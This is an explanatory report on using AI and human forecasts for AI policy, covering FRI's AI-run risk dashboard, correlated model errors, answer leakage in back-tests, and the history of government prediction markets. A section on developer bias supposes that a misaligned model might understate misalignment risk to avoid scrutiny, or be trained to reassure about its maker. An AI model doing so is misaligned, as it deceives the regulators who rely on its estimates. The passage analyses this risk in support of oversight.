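In an invented example, players build walls mainly when a neighbour threatens them. Starting from a saved game, a player who builds walls loses a city 28% of the time, compared with 10% for one who doesn't. Researchers then replay the game 1,000 times from that save, forcing the player to build walls in half the replays and preventing it in the other half. The player loses a city in 12% of the replays with walls and 24% of those without. A good forecaster should answer 28% and 10% when asked how likely the player is to lose a city after choosing to build walls or choosing not to, but 12% and 24% when asked how walls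 affect that risk. A forecaster who answered 28% and 10% to both questions would advise against building walls, even though walls halve the risk of losing a city.

FRI had published no results from these games by November. Good results would show that a system can distinguish the two kinds of question, a skill that policy advice requires. They would be weaker evidence that it has the knowledge to predict the effects of a real law. Freeciv has fixed rules that players can read, whereas nobody has a complete account of how AI companies would respond to a licensing requirement.

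### Forecasting AI progress

Human forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, as Todd documents, and AI forecasters seem to make the same mistake. Astral Codex Ten gives an example from the summer of 2026, when leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

One such failure would not prove that the method is bad, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Some of the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten regard the errors of recent years as one large mistake about AI that need not continue. Others suspect that the usual approach of starting from a base rate and making small adjustments works badly for questions about AI. If they are right, an AI system could be wrong for the same reason, even if it follows this approach more diligently than any person.

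FRI's researchers said that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix the problem, because the forecaster raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow from faster progress. An agency could instead ask for conditional forecasts under fast and slow progress, but AI systems have done worse on conditional questions. The bias also matters for estimates of danger, because both human experts and AI systems expect faster progress to increase the risk.

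### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of risk forecasts by AI systems, on 11 September 2026. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains how it works. FRI chooses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of general ability, with no more than one from each family of models. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model does its own web research and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources, according to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

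The table compares the 10 September forecasts with the answers LEAP's experts gave to similar questions in May and June. A catastrophe here is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity.

| Deadline | AI catastrophe: AIRO | AI catastrophe: LEAP experts | Any catastrophe: AIRO | Any catastrophe: LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
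| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

For 2050, the individual models' estimates of an AI catastrophe ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two models' estimates must both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. The estimates also imply that the risk rises quickly, since the annual risk between September 2027 and the end of 2030 would average about 0.14%, or 14 times the risk in the first year.

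Harford, writing 12 days after the launch, reported AIRO's estimate for 2050 as under 5%. The weekly updates may explain the difference. If so, an agency that used the estimate would need to know whether it changed because of new evidence or because the models' output varied on the same question.

AIRO also measures how the models' risk estimates depend on AI progress. The models' median forecast for the leading score on the Epoch index on 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. This effect is much smaller than the fivefold gap between the models' highest and lowest estimates for 2050, although several years of unexpectedly fast progress could have a larger effect.

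Separate forecasts cover smaller harms, including human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. A typical threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so an event could cross it without killing anyone. FRI's launch announcement gives figures only for catastrophes and refers readers to the dashboard for the rest. Forecasts of smaller harms will be easier to check than forecasts of catastrophes, but evidence of their accuracy will build up slowly. If an agency collects 52 weekly forecasts of whether a large cyberattack will happen this year, it can check them all against only one outcome.

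FRI cites the ForecastBench result as a reason to trust AIRO. In its September announcement, FRI says a model "reached parity" with superforecasters, omitting the "likely" in the title of its July article. Even true parity on questions that resolve within months would not show that models can estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2100, since superforecasters themselves have no demonstrated skill at that.

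The models may also be repeating published estimates. AIRO's figures of 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% are close to the 0.35%, 5% and 12% that the XPT's domain experts gave in 2022 for the same three dates. This could be a coincidence, but the models can search the web, and the XPT results are easy to find. FRI could test this by blocking access to earlier surveys and comparing the answers, though the models may have learned the figures in training.

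### Shared errors and leaked answers

Four models provide less independent evidence than four people who have studied different things. If each forecast has an error with variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If four forecasts have independent errors, each with variance σ², the error of their average has variance 0.25σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.85σ², so the four are worth about 1.2 independent forecasts. AIRO uses a median instead of an average, but that doesn't remove an error most of the models share. The four models come from two companies and probably learned from much of the same text. Nobody can measure how strongly their errors about AI catastrophe are correlated, because there are no outcomes to compare the forecasts with. Close agreement between the models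 is therefore a poor reason for confidence.

Back-tests can make an AI forecaster look better than it is. Developers like them because they can ask a system about past events thousands of times and see which changes improve its score. But the model may have learned the outcome in training, or may find it in a web page updated after the event. Suppose a system's true average Brier score is 0.20. If the answers to 5% of the questions leak and it gets those exactly right, its score improves to 0.19, which could move it past a slightly better competitor. Alur and colleagues found leaks in 1.65% of their system's search results despite trying to prevent them.

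A live test such as FutureEval avoids the problem because nobody knows the answers yet, but it can't test long-range skill without long waits. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from a model and then asking it to forecast them. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1990 could forecast the next 25 years in an afternoon. Its developers would have to keep every later document out of the training data. Even a good result would not show that the skill extends to superhuman AI.

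### When a developer's model assesses its developer

An agency that relied on AIRO would ask OpenAI's and Anthropic's models about dangers that those companies may create. A developer could train a model to give reassuring answers about its products, or do so by accident while training it to sound balanced. In September, an Anthropic model gave the lowest estimate for 2050 and an OpenAI model gave the highest. These estimates don't show whether either model favours its maker, because the question covers AI from every company.

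A better check is to ask each model about specific incidents at each company. Suppose OpenAI's model gives a 5% chance of a serious security breach at OpenAI next year and 12% at Anthropic, while Anthropic's model gives the reverse. Each model would appear to favour its own developer, and the outcomes of many such questions could show which was more accurate. The agency could also include models from companies with less at stake, although AIRO's rule of choosing the highest scorers may exclude them. It would need to record which version of a model gave each forecast, since a company can change its model from week to week.

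An AI system asked to estimate the probability of misalignment may itself be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. If it understood the purpose of the question, it might give a low probability to avoid scrutiny. A model without such goals could honestly give the same answer, so regulators couldn't rely on the estimate alone to detect misalignment. They would need other evidence, such as tests of what the model does when it appears to be unsupervised.

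## How institutions have used forecasts, and what use the evidence supports

AI systems have made forecasts easy to produce, but institutions benefit from them only if they use them. Governments and companies have collected forecasts for more than two decades, and outsiders can trace very few decisions to them.

### The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market

The team behind the Policy Analysis Market chose prediction markets as its method before deciding what to use them for. Hanson recounts in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that in 2000 Michael Foster, who ran quantum computing research at the National Science Foundation, persuaded the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to fund work on prediction markets. Hanson's team planned to cover eight countries in the Middle East. Every quarter, traders would forecast each country's military activity, political stability and economic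 growth, and American military and financial involvement there. They could also bet on combinations, such as how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability in the region and the price of oil.

No policymaker had asked for answers to these questions, though they were the kind a policymaker might ask. The team considered running the market inside the government but decided against it, partly because no single agency was strongly interested in working with them.

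On 28 July 2003, two senators complained that the Pentagon was about to let people bet on terrorist attacks. One of them, Ron Wyden, called the project a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" (*A CASE FOR TERROR FUTURES?*, 2003). The Pentagon cancelled it the next morning, before anyone outside the project could trade. Hanson says the accusation was false, and that nobody in Congress asked whether it was true or whether the team could drop the most offensive parts.

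DARPA had done a lot to create that impression. A sample screen on the market's website included the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. In May, DARPA had described the wider programme to Congress in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel. Even in its cancellation notice, *FUTUREMAP PROGRAM CANCELED* (2003), DARPA said the research was meant to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks".

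The first test would have given 100 people only $100 each, and the rules limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. In an early trial, about a dozen students made only about a dozen trades in total, although a later design did well in the laboratory. The episode shows how quickly a market on violent events can lose political support, but not whether officials would have used its prices.

### The US intelligence community's internal market

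The next American attempt ran for ten years on the government's classified network. IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence opened the market in 2010, and staff with security clearance traded points instead of money. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

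Few of those forecasts reached policymakers. One official estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market 10 to 20 times in its lifetime, or once for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. None of the officials interviewed for the study knew of any attempt to put forecasts from IARPA's better-known 2011–2015 tournament into finished reports. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's long-range assessments, took over the market for a time, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA decided that its job was to develop methods rather than operate them, and funding ran out in 2020.

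Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about what had gone wrong. Sixty per cent cited bureaucratic obstacles, such as the lack of an office responsible for using the forecasts. Some thought analysts feared a permanent record of their mistakes. Fifty-six per cent mentioned a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 48% said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% thought the system was too hard to use.

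These percentages are a rough guide to the causes, because they come from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting projects last, and the researchers found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects. But the interviewees' main explanation fits the market's history, since two organisations, one after the other, declined to run it permanently.

It is also uncertain how much the agencies lost by ignoring the market. A 2018 study found the market's forecasts more accurate than intelligence reports, but the researchers had to ask five other analysts to infer probabilities from the reports. Those analysts had already made their own forecasts on the same questions, which could have influenced how they read the reports. Mandel (2019) disputes the study's conclusion.

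Numbers would at least have made the comparison easier. Under the intelligence community's standards, "likely" means anything from 55% to 80%, so an official who would act at 70% cannot tell from that word whether to act. For *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022), Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen asked officials what "moderately likely" meant. Most answers fell between 50% and 75%, and most of the officials said they would prefer percentages.

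This seems to contradict the finding that decision-makers lacked interest. Both studies drew on 25 interviews and shared an author, so they may report the views of the same people. The most likely explanation is that officials prefer a number to a vague word but have no use for a number about the wrong question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* says that IARPA chose tournament questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of their relevance to policy.

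### Cosmic Bazaar, INFER and Google

Ciocca and colleagues list 14 American government forecasting programmes since 1994, of which 11 had closed by 2022. Many were research projects with a planned end, but few led to anything permanent. They consider Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform that the British government set up for its own staff, a success and a more promising model.

Cosmic Bazaar's effect on decisions is hard to judge from outside. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reported that the government did not publish the results and that it was too early to assess the platform's impact. A former Treasury adviser who now runs forecasting workshops for officials says that Britain has since closed its internal forecasting market, presumably Cosmic Bazaar. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of crowd forecasting software for "high priority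 questions related to analysis and assessment". Officials evidently still wanted such forecasts, but the notice does not describe how they had used earlier ones.

INFER, an American platform linked to the National Intelligence Council, started in 2021 and later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It had an official customer from the beginning, which the Policy Analysis Market never did. But no decision is publicly known to have changed because of its forecasts, and people who follow forecasting closely have asked who reads its reports. One experienced forecaster found the visible benefits of INFER and Metaculus disappointing given how much Open Philanthropy had spent on them, though he acknowledged that they might have had private influence he could not see.

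Google has run internal prediction markets since 2005. The person who built the current one in 2020 says in the Asterisk essay that he and his predecessors filled their markets with entertaining questions to attract employees. The essay is about who uses forecasts, yet it gives no example of a decision that either market changed. This is weak evidence that neither did, since a company has little reason to publicise such decisions, but it does suggest that the markets served their traders at least as much as Google's managers.

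*Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, an essay by a former member of the Good Judgment Project, says that few firms tried internal forecasting and that most of those later abandoned it. Institutions have also made little use of public forecasts. The Asterisk essay, by a former Metaculus employee, says that the site produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years but had "minimal institutional impact". Kalshi opened weekly markets on COVID-19 in 2021, but no hospital system or public health agency seems to have adopted them.

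### What AI forecasts have changed so far

In the clearest example of an AI forecast affecting a decision, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) invited researchers to apply for money to build better AI benchmarks. The XPT's participants had earlier expected AI systems to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's effects did not depend much on benchmark scores. The funder's public announcement cites the XPT, and Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, says the funder told FRI that the results had played a part in the decision.

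This is a real but modest success. The funder already supported FRI and was interested in forecasting, so it was much easier to persuade than a government department would have been. It also responded to the general finding that benchmarks were becoming less useful, so any forecast of rapid saturation would have supported the same decision. The XPT's forecasters badly underestimated some of the scores, but accurate forecasts would only have strengthened the case for new benchmarks.

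Rosenberg makes larger claims that outsiders can't check. He says FRI's research has informed frontier AI companies' decisions about their capability scaling policies, which tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The work for companies has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them. According to Rosenberg, FRI has also advised senior American national security officials and informed research at American and British government agencies. He says confidentiality prevents him from giving details.

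These claims are plausible, because in its biosecurity study FRI asked the kind of question a company faces when it sets a threshold. However, no company appears to have said publicly which threshold or safeguard it changed because of FRI. A company could confirm the claims by publishing the forecast, its policy before and after, and the reason for the change. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a forecast changed a policy or the company cited it to support a decision it had already made.

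Citations are easier to verify. Rosenberg lists the International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments, and Stanford's AI Index among the publications that cite FRI. He also says FRI has presented to the Congressional Budget Office, the US government's AI testing centre and Britain's science department. This shows that influential people know about the forecasts, whereas many American intelligence analysts did not know about their own market.

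Forecasts that influence decisions can also do harm. One critic of FRI suggested that the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have weakened companies' policies. The biosecurity study gives a more concrete reason for concern, because AI matched a team of expert virologists years before most participants expected it to. A company that had scheduled its safeguards by their forecast would have been years late. The study's conditional forecast, that risk would increase fivefold once AI matched the virologists, would have given a company reason to act as soon as the result came in.

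### The dispute over funding

In 2026 a trader who had once led Manifold's rankings argued that the effective altruism movement should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that it had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. After spending that much, he wrote, funders should be able to point to better decisions, as they can point to hens released from cages or children protected from malaria. He suspected that people kept supporting forecasting because they enjoy it.

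His total is an estimate that isn't based on a full list of grants. He attributes tens of millions of dollars to FRI, millions a year to Metaculus and further millions to several smaller groups. Those figures make a total near $100 million plausible but don't establish it. Rosenberg's reply did not dispute the number. The trader also mentioned about $500 billion a year in prediction-market trading. That is in line with Kalshi's and Polymarket's trading in July 2026, but most of that trading was betting on sport, so the figure doesn't measure spending to inform decisions.

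Rosenberg replied that much of the benefit is private, and compared FRI with think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose influence is also spread out and hard to measure. He shares several of the criticisms. He has been "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities, and he would like forecasts to come with deeper research into the reasons behind them. He expects it to become clear over the next few years which forecasters governments should trust on AI.

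One reader objected that it is not enough to say that forecasts informed a policy, because the policy could have become worse. Another, who helps run a platform for predicting the results of social science studies, said she did not know of any randomised trials but was working on one. A funder could run such a trial by showing forecasts to a random half of its grant committees, then checking whether they made different choices than the other half and, later, whether those choices turned out better.

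A benefit that is small relative to the budgets involved would justify the spending on forecasts. If forecasts improve the results of $10 billion of spending on AI policy and research by 1%, they are worth $100 million. If they influence only $100 million of that spending, they would have to double its value to be worth as much. The case for funding them therefore depends on how much spending they influence, which the public cannot determine from confidential examples.

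Cheap AI forecasts weaken one argument against funding forecasting. An AI forecast can cost $8, compared with $10,000 for a panel of superforecasters. Rosenberg expects AI systems at this price to answer the exact question an official asks, use confidential documents and explain their reasoning. This would help address the complaint that forecasters answer questions nobody has asked.

The intelligence market had 190,000 forecasts, but analysts had no professional reason to use them. The former Treasury adviser describes similar obstacles in Britain. He says senior officials often don't know which risks to examine, and a minister's private office would probably send back a submission containing a bare percentage as too technical. In his experience, the most useful moment comes when two people in a meeting discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart and have to explain why.

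He also thinks funders have spent too much on platforms and reports and too little on helping the officials who might use them. He says the training team for Britain's 50,000 policy officials wanted workshops, but he could not get funding for them. He sells this kind of help, so he stands to gain from the argument, but it matches what the American interviewees said.

### When a forecast should change the decision

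One of those interviewees said that most important foreign policy decisions do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. That is true of any decision that would be the same at both probabilities. A forecaster can check whether it would be by working out the probability at which the decision would change.

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of losing 100 units. If that chance is p, the measure saves 0.5 × p × 100 units on average, so it is worthwhile if p is above 2%. LEAP's median expert put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The measure would therefore be worthwhile only if progress is rapid.

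More precision about the risk within each world would make little difference. The decision in the slow world is the same at 0.5% as at 1.5%, and in the rapid world it is the same at 3% as at 10%. The official mainly needs to know which world she is in. If q is the chance of rapid progress, and we ignore cases in between, the overall risk is

1% + (4% × q)

This is above 2% if q is above 25%. LEAP's average expert gave 23% for a similar rapid scenario, but that was the expected share of votes for the scenario, not its probability. Using it as q would give a risk of 1.92%, just too low to justify the measure, but the margin is too small to rely on such a substitute.

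The official may also be able to wait. Suppose she will learn for certain which world she is in, but adopting the measure late would reduce the risk by a quarter instead of half. The table shows the average savings minus the cost.

| Choice | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Wait, and adopt only if progress is rapid | 0 | +0.25 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |

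Adopting the measure now is better than waiting if the chance of rapid progress is above 29%. If a late start lost none of the benefit, waiting would always be better. A forecast of how long the measure takes to set up can therefore matter as much as a forecast of AI progress.

Evidence from the next year or two can move the official's estimate across the line. Suppose she starts with a 20% chance of rapid progress, which gives an overall risk of 1.8%. She watches whether AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own by a certain date. She gives this an 80% chance if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it is slow. If it happens, the chance of rapid progress rises to 50% and the overall risk to 3%. If it doesn't, they fall to about 6% and 1.2%. Forecasters can help her by predicting the result early, and she can check their accuracy later.

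The 1% and 5% estimates are judgements that nobody can verify in time, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing restrictions on them. The result also depends on how well the measure works and what it costs. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile only above 10%, so neither estimate would justify it. If it cost a tenth as much, it would be worthwhile above 0.2%, so both estimates would justify it and the official could adopt it without a forecast.

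### Advice, triggers and binding rules

An institution can give a forecast more or less influence over a decision. It can treat the forecast as advice and weigh it alongside other evidence. It can agree in advance that a forecast above a certain level will trigger a review or some other step. Or it can let the forecast determine the decision, as in futarchy.

In all the uses described so far, forecasts served as advice, and the main weakness of advice is that officials can ignore it, as the intelligence agencies did. A stronger version would require analysts to mention a relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Sixty per cent of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed supported this requirement. Others feared it would become an empty formality or make analysts resent the forecasts. Several interviewees also thought the forecasts needed a senior official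 to champion them, for example by asking to see them in reports.

A trigger makes forecasts harder to ignore because it fixes the response before anyone knows the forecast. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. Reviewing plans is a sensible response to such a signal because a review after a false alarm does far less harm than an unnecessary ban. If a review would prevent harm ten times as great as its own burden when the danger is real, a trigger at a 10% probability of danger is about right, even though up to nine in ten reviews would find nothing.

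The more a decision depends on a forecast, the more people gain by distorting it. If the forecast is only advice, moving it from 9% to 11% achieves little. If a forecast of 10% triggers a review, the same change starts one, and under a binding rule it could block a product. Traders can distort a forecast by manipulating the market price, and the organiser of a panel can do it by choosing the experts. Suppose five experts say 4%, 6%, 9%, 12% and 15%, so that the median is 9%. If the organiser replaces the expert who said 4% with one who says 12%, the median rises to 12% and triggers the review.

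The experts can also distort the result. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 8% and says 15% worsens her expected score by only 0.005. Someone who cares about AI policy may gladly accept that penalty. One official told Ciocca and colleagues that there was "a fair amount of gaming" on a classified platform, even though little depended on the forecasts. An agency that uses triggers should choose its panel before it sets the threshold, and require the forecast to stay above it for several weeks.

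A warning can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose the chance of an AI incident is 20% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts, and a binding rule makes it act whenever the published forecast is 15% or more. Any forecast at or above 15% triggers action, which lowers the chance to 5%, while any forecast below 15% leaves the chance at 20%. Forecasters therefore cannot publish a correct number under this rule.

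Forecasts cause less trouble when they only advise officials, because the response is less abrupt. Suppose the government's chance of acting rises steadily from zero when the forecast is 0% to certainty when it is 20%. A forecast of 11.4% would then be correct, because the government would have a 57% chance of acting and the average risk would be 11.4%. But the forecaster would have to predict how the government would react to her forecast, and officials who read the forecast could not tell that doing nothing would leave the risk at 20%.

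Asking for two conditional forecasts, such as 20% without action and 5% with it, is better than asking for one forecast, provided that the forecasters avoid the confounding problem discussed earlier. Both can be correct whatever the government does. Scoring is also fairer. With a single forecast, someone whose warning of 20% persuades the government to cut the risk to 5% would have an expected Brier score of 0.07, which is worse than the 0.0475 of someone who said 5% all along, so the institution would penalise her for a warning that worked.

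Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. Sarma and colleagues describe how it became a target for the whole industry, because companies believed they would fall behind if they missed it. Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon may likewise speed its arrival by attracting money and researchers. They may also encourage safety research and regulation. An agency that publishes a forecast of early arrival should therefore consider who else will act on it. Keeping the forecast secret would avoid some of these effects, but nobody outside the agency could check it.

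**Public accountability.** The Policy Analysis Market collapsed partly because the public first heard about it from its opponents. An official who receives a forecast as advice remains responsible for the decision and can explain it. A rule that binds officials to follow the forecast weakens that responsibility, because officials can blame the forecast, forecasters can say they never chose the policy, and voters can't remove a panel of anonymous forecasters.

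A trigger can be more democratic than either if a legislature sets it. Legislators would decide how serious a risk must be to justify a review, which is a judgement about values. Forecasters would estimate the risk, and the agency would have to publish its reasons for acting or not acting. A company that objected could dispute those reasons rather than the median forecast.

The case for using forecasts as advice or to trigger reviews is therefore much stronger than the case for rules that bind institutions to act on them. No institution described here has let a forecast alone determine an important decision. Problems with gaming and accountability would be worst for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because nobody could show in time that a forecast was wrong.

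### Forecasts and the alternatives

An institution that rejects crowd forecasts needs another basis for its expectations about AI. It can ask experts, listen to the people who run AI companies, or test AI systems.

Experts' unaided opinions have a poor record on AI. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Even direct experience can mislead people. In a randomised trial by METR in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools may well be more useful, but the gap between what the programmers believed and what the trial measured is a good reason to check experts' forecasts against outcomes. A panel can record and combine the same experts' forecasts.

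The Asterisk essay describes a case outside AI in which prediction markets did better than experts. In June 2025, many Middle East specialists dismissed the idea that the United States would soon attack Iran's nuclear sites. Markets put the chance at 58% that week, and the attack took place. This is one success, picked out afterwards by a supporter of forecasting, so it proves little about markets in general. The same essay reports that Kalshi put the chance of German COVID-19 cases passing a certain level at 3%, and they passed it. It also notes that markets mostly track dangers already in the news, because a question has to be well known before it attracts many traders. Institutions still need specialists to notice new dangers and suggest questions about them.

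Company leaders have information that outside forecasters lack, such as the results of unreleased models. Todd's comparison suggests that their predictions of rapid progress deserve some weight, even though events often took longer than they said. But leaders also have reasons to exaggerate, since they benefit from attracting investors and shaping regulation. Company spending is harder to exaggerate. Sarma and colleagues rate investment and computing power among the most robust signals of the direction of AI progress, and specific predicted dates among the least. By "robust" they mean consistent and independent, so a highly rated signal can still be wrong if companies all make the same expensive mistake.

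Capability tests provide the most direct evidence about a system that already exists. A regulator can describe what a model did, and the company can repeat the test. But companies can influence tests too. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems, but the public learned this only when OpenAI announced a model's results on it. The version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard differed substantially from the one it released. According to Sarma and colleagues, independent testers often find lower scores than developers report, so a regulator should rely on its own tests where it can.

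A test also can't show what next year's model will do, or how likely anyone is to misuse this one. Forecasts are most useful for the first question, because new results will soon show whether they were right. In a decision about releasing a model next month, test results should count for much more than the opinions of forecasters who have never used it. If a law won't be enforced for three years, the models it will cover can't be tested yet. Legislators could use forecasts of future test results to decide when to start drafting the law, and use the actual results to determine when its strictest requirements apply.
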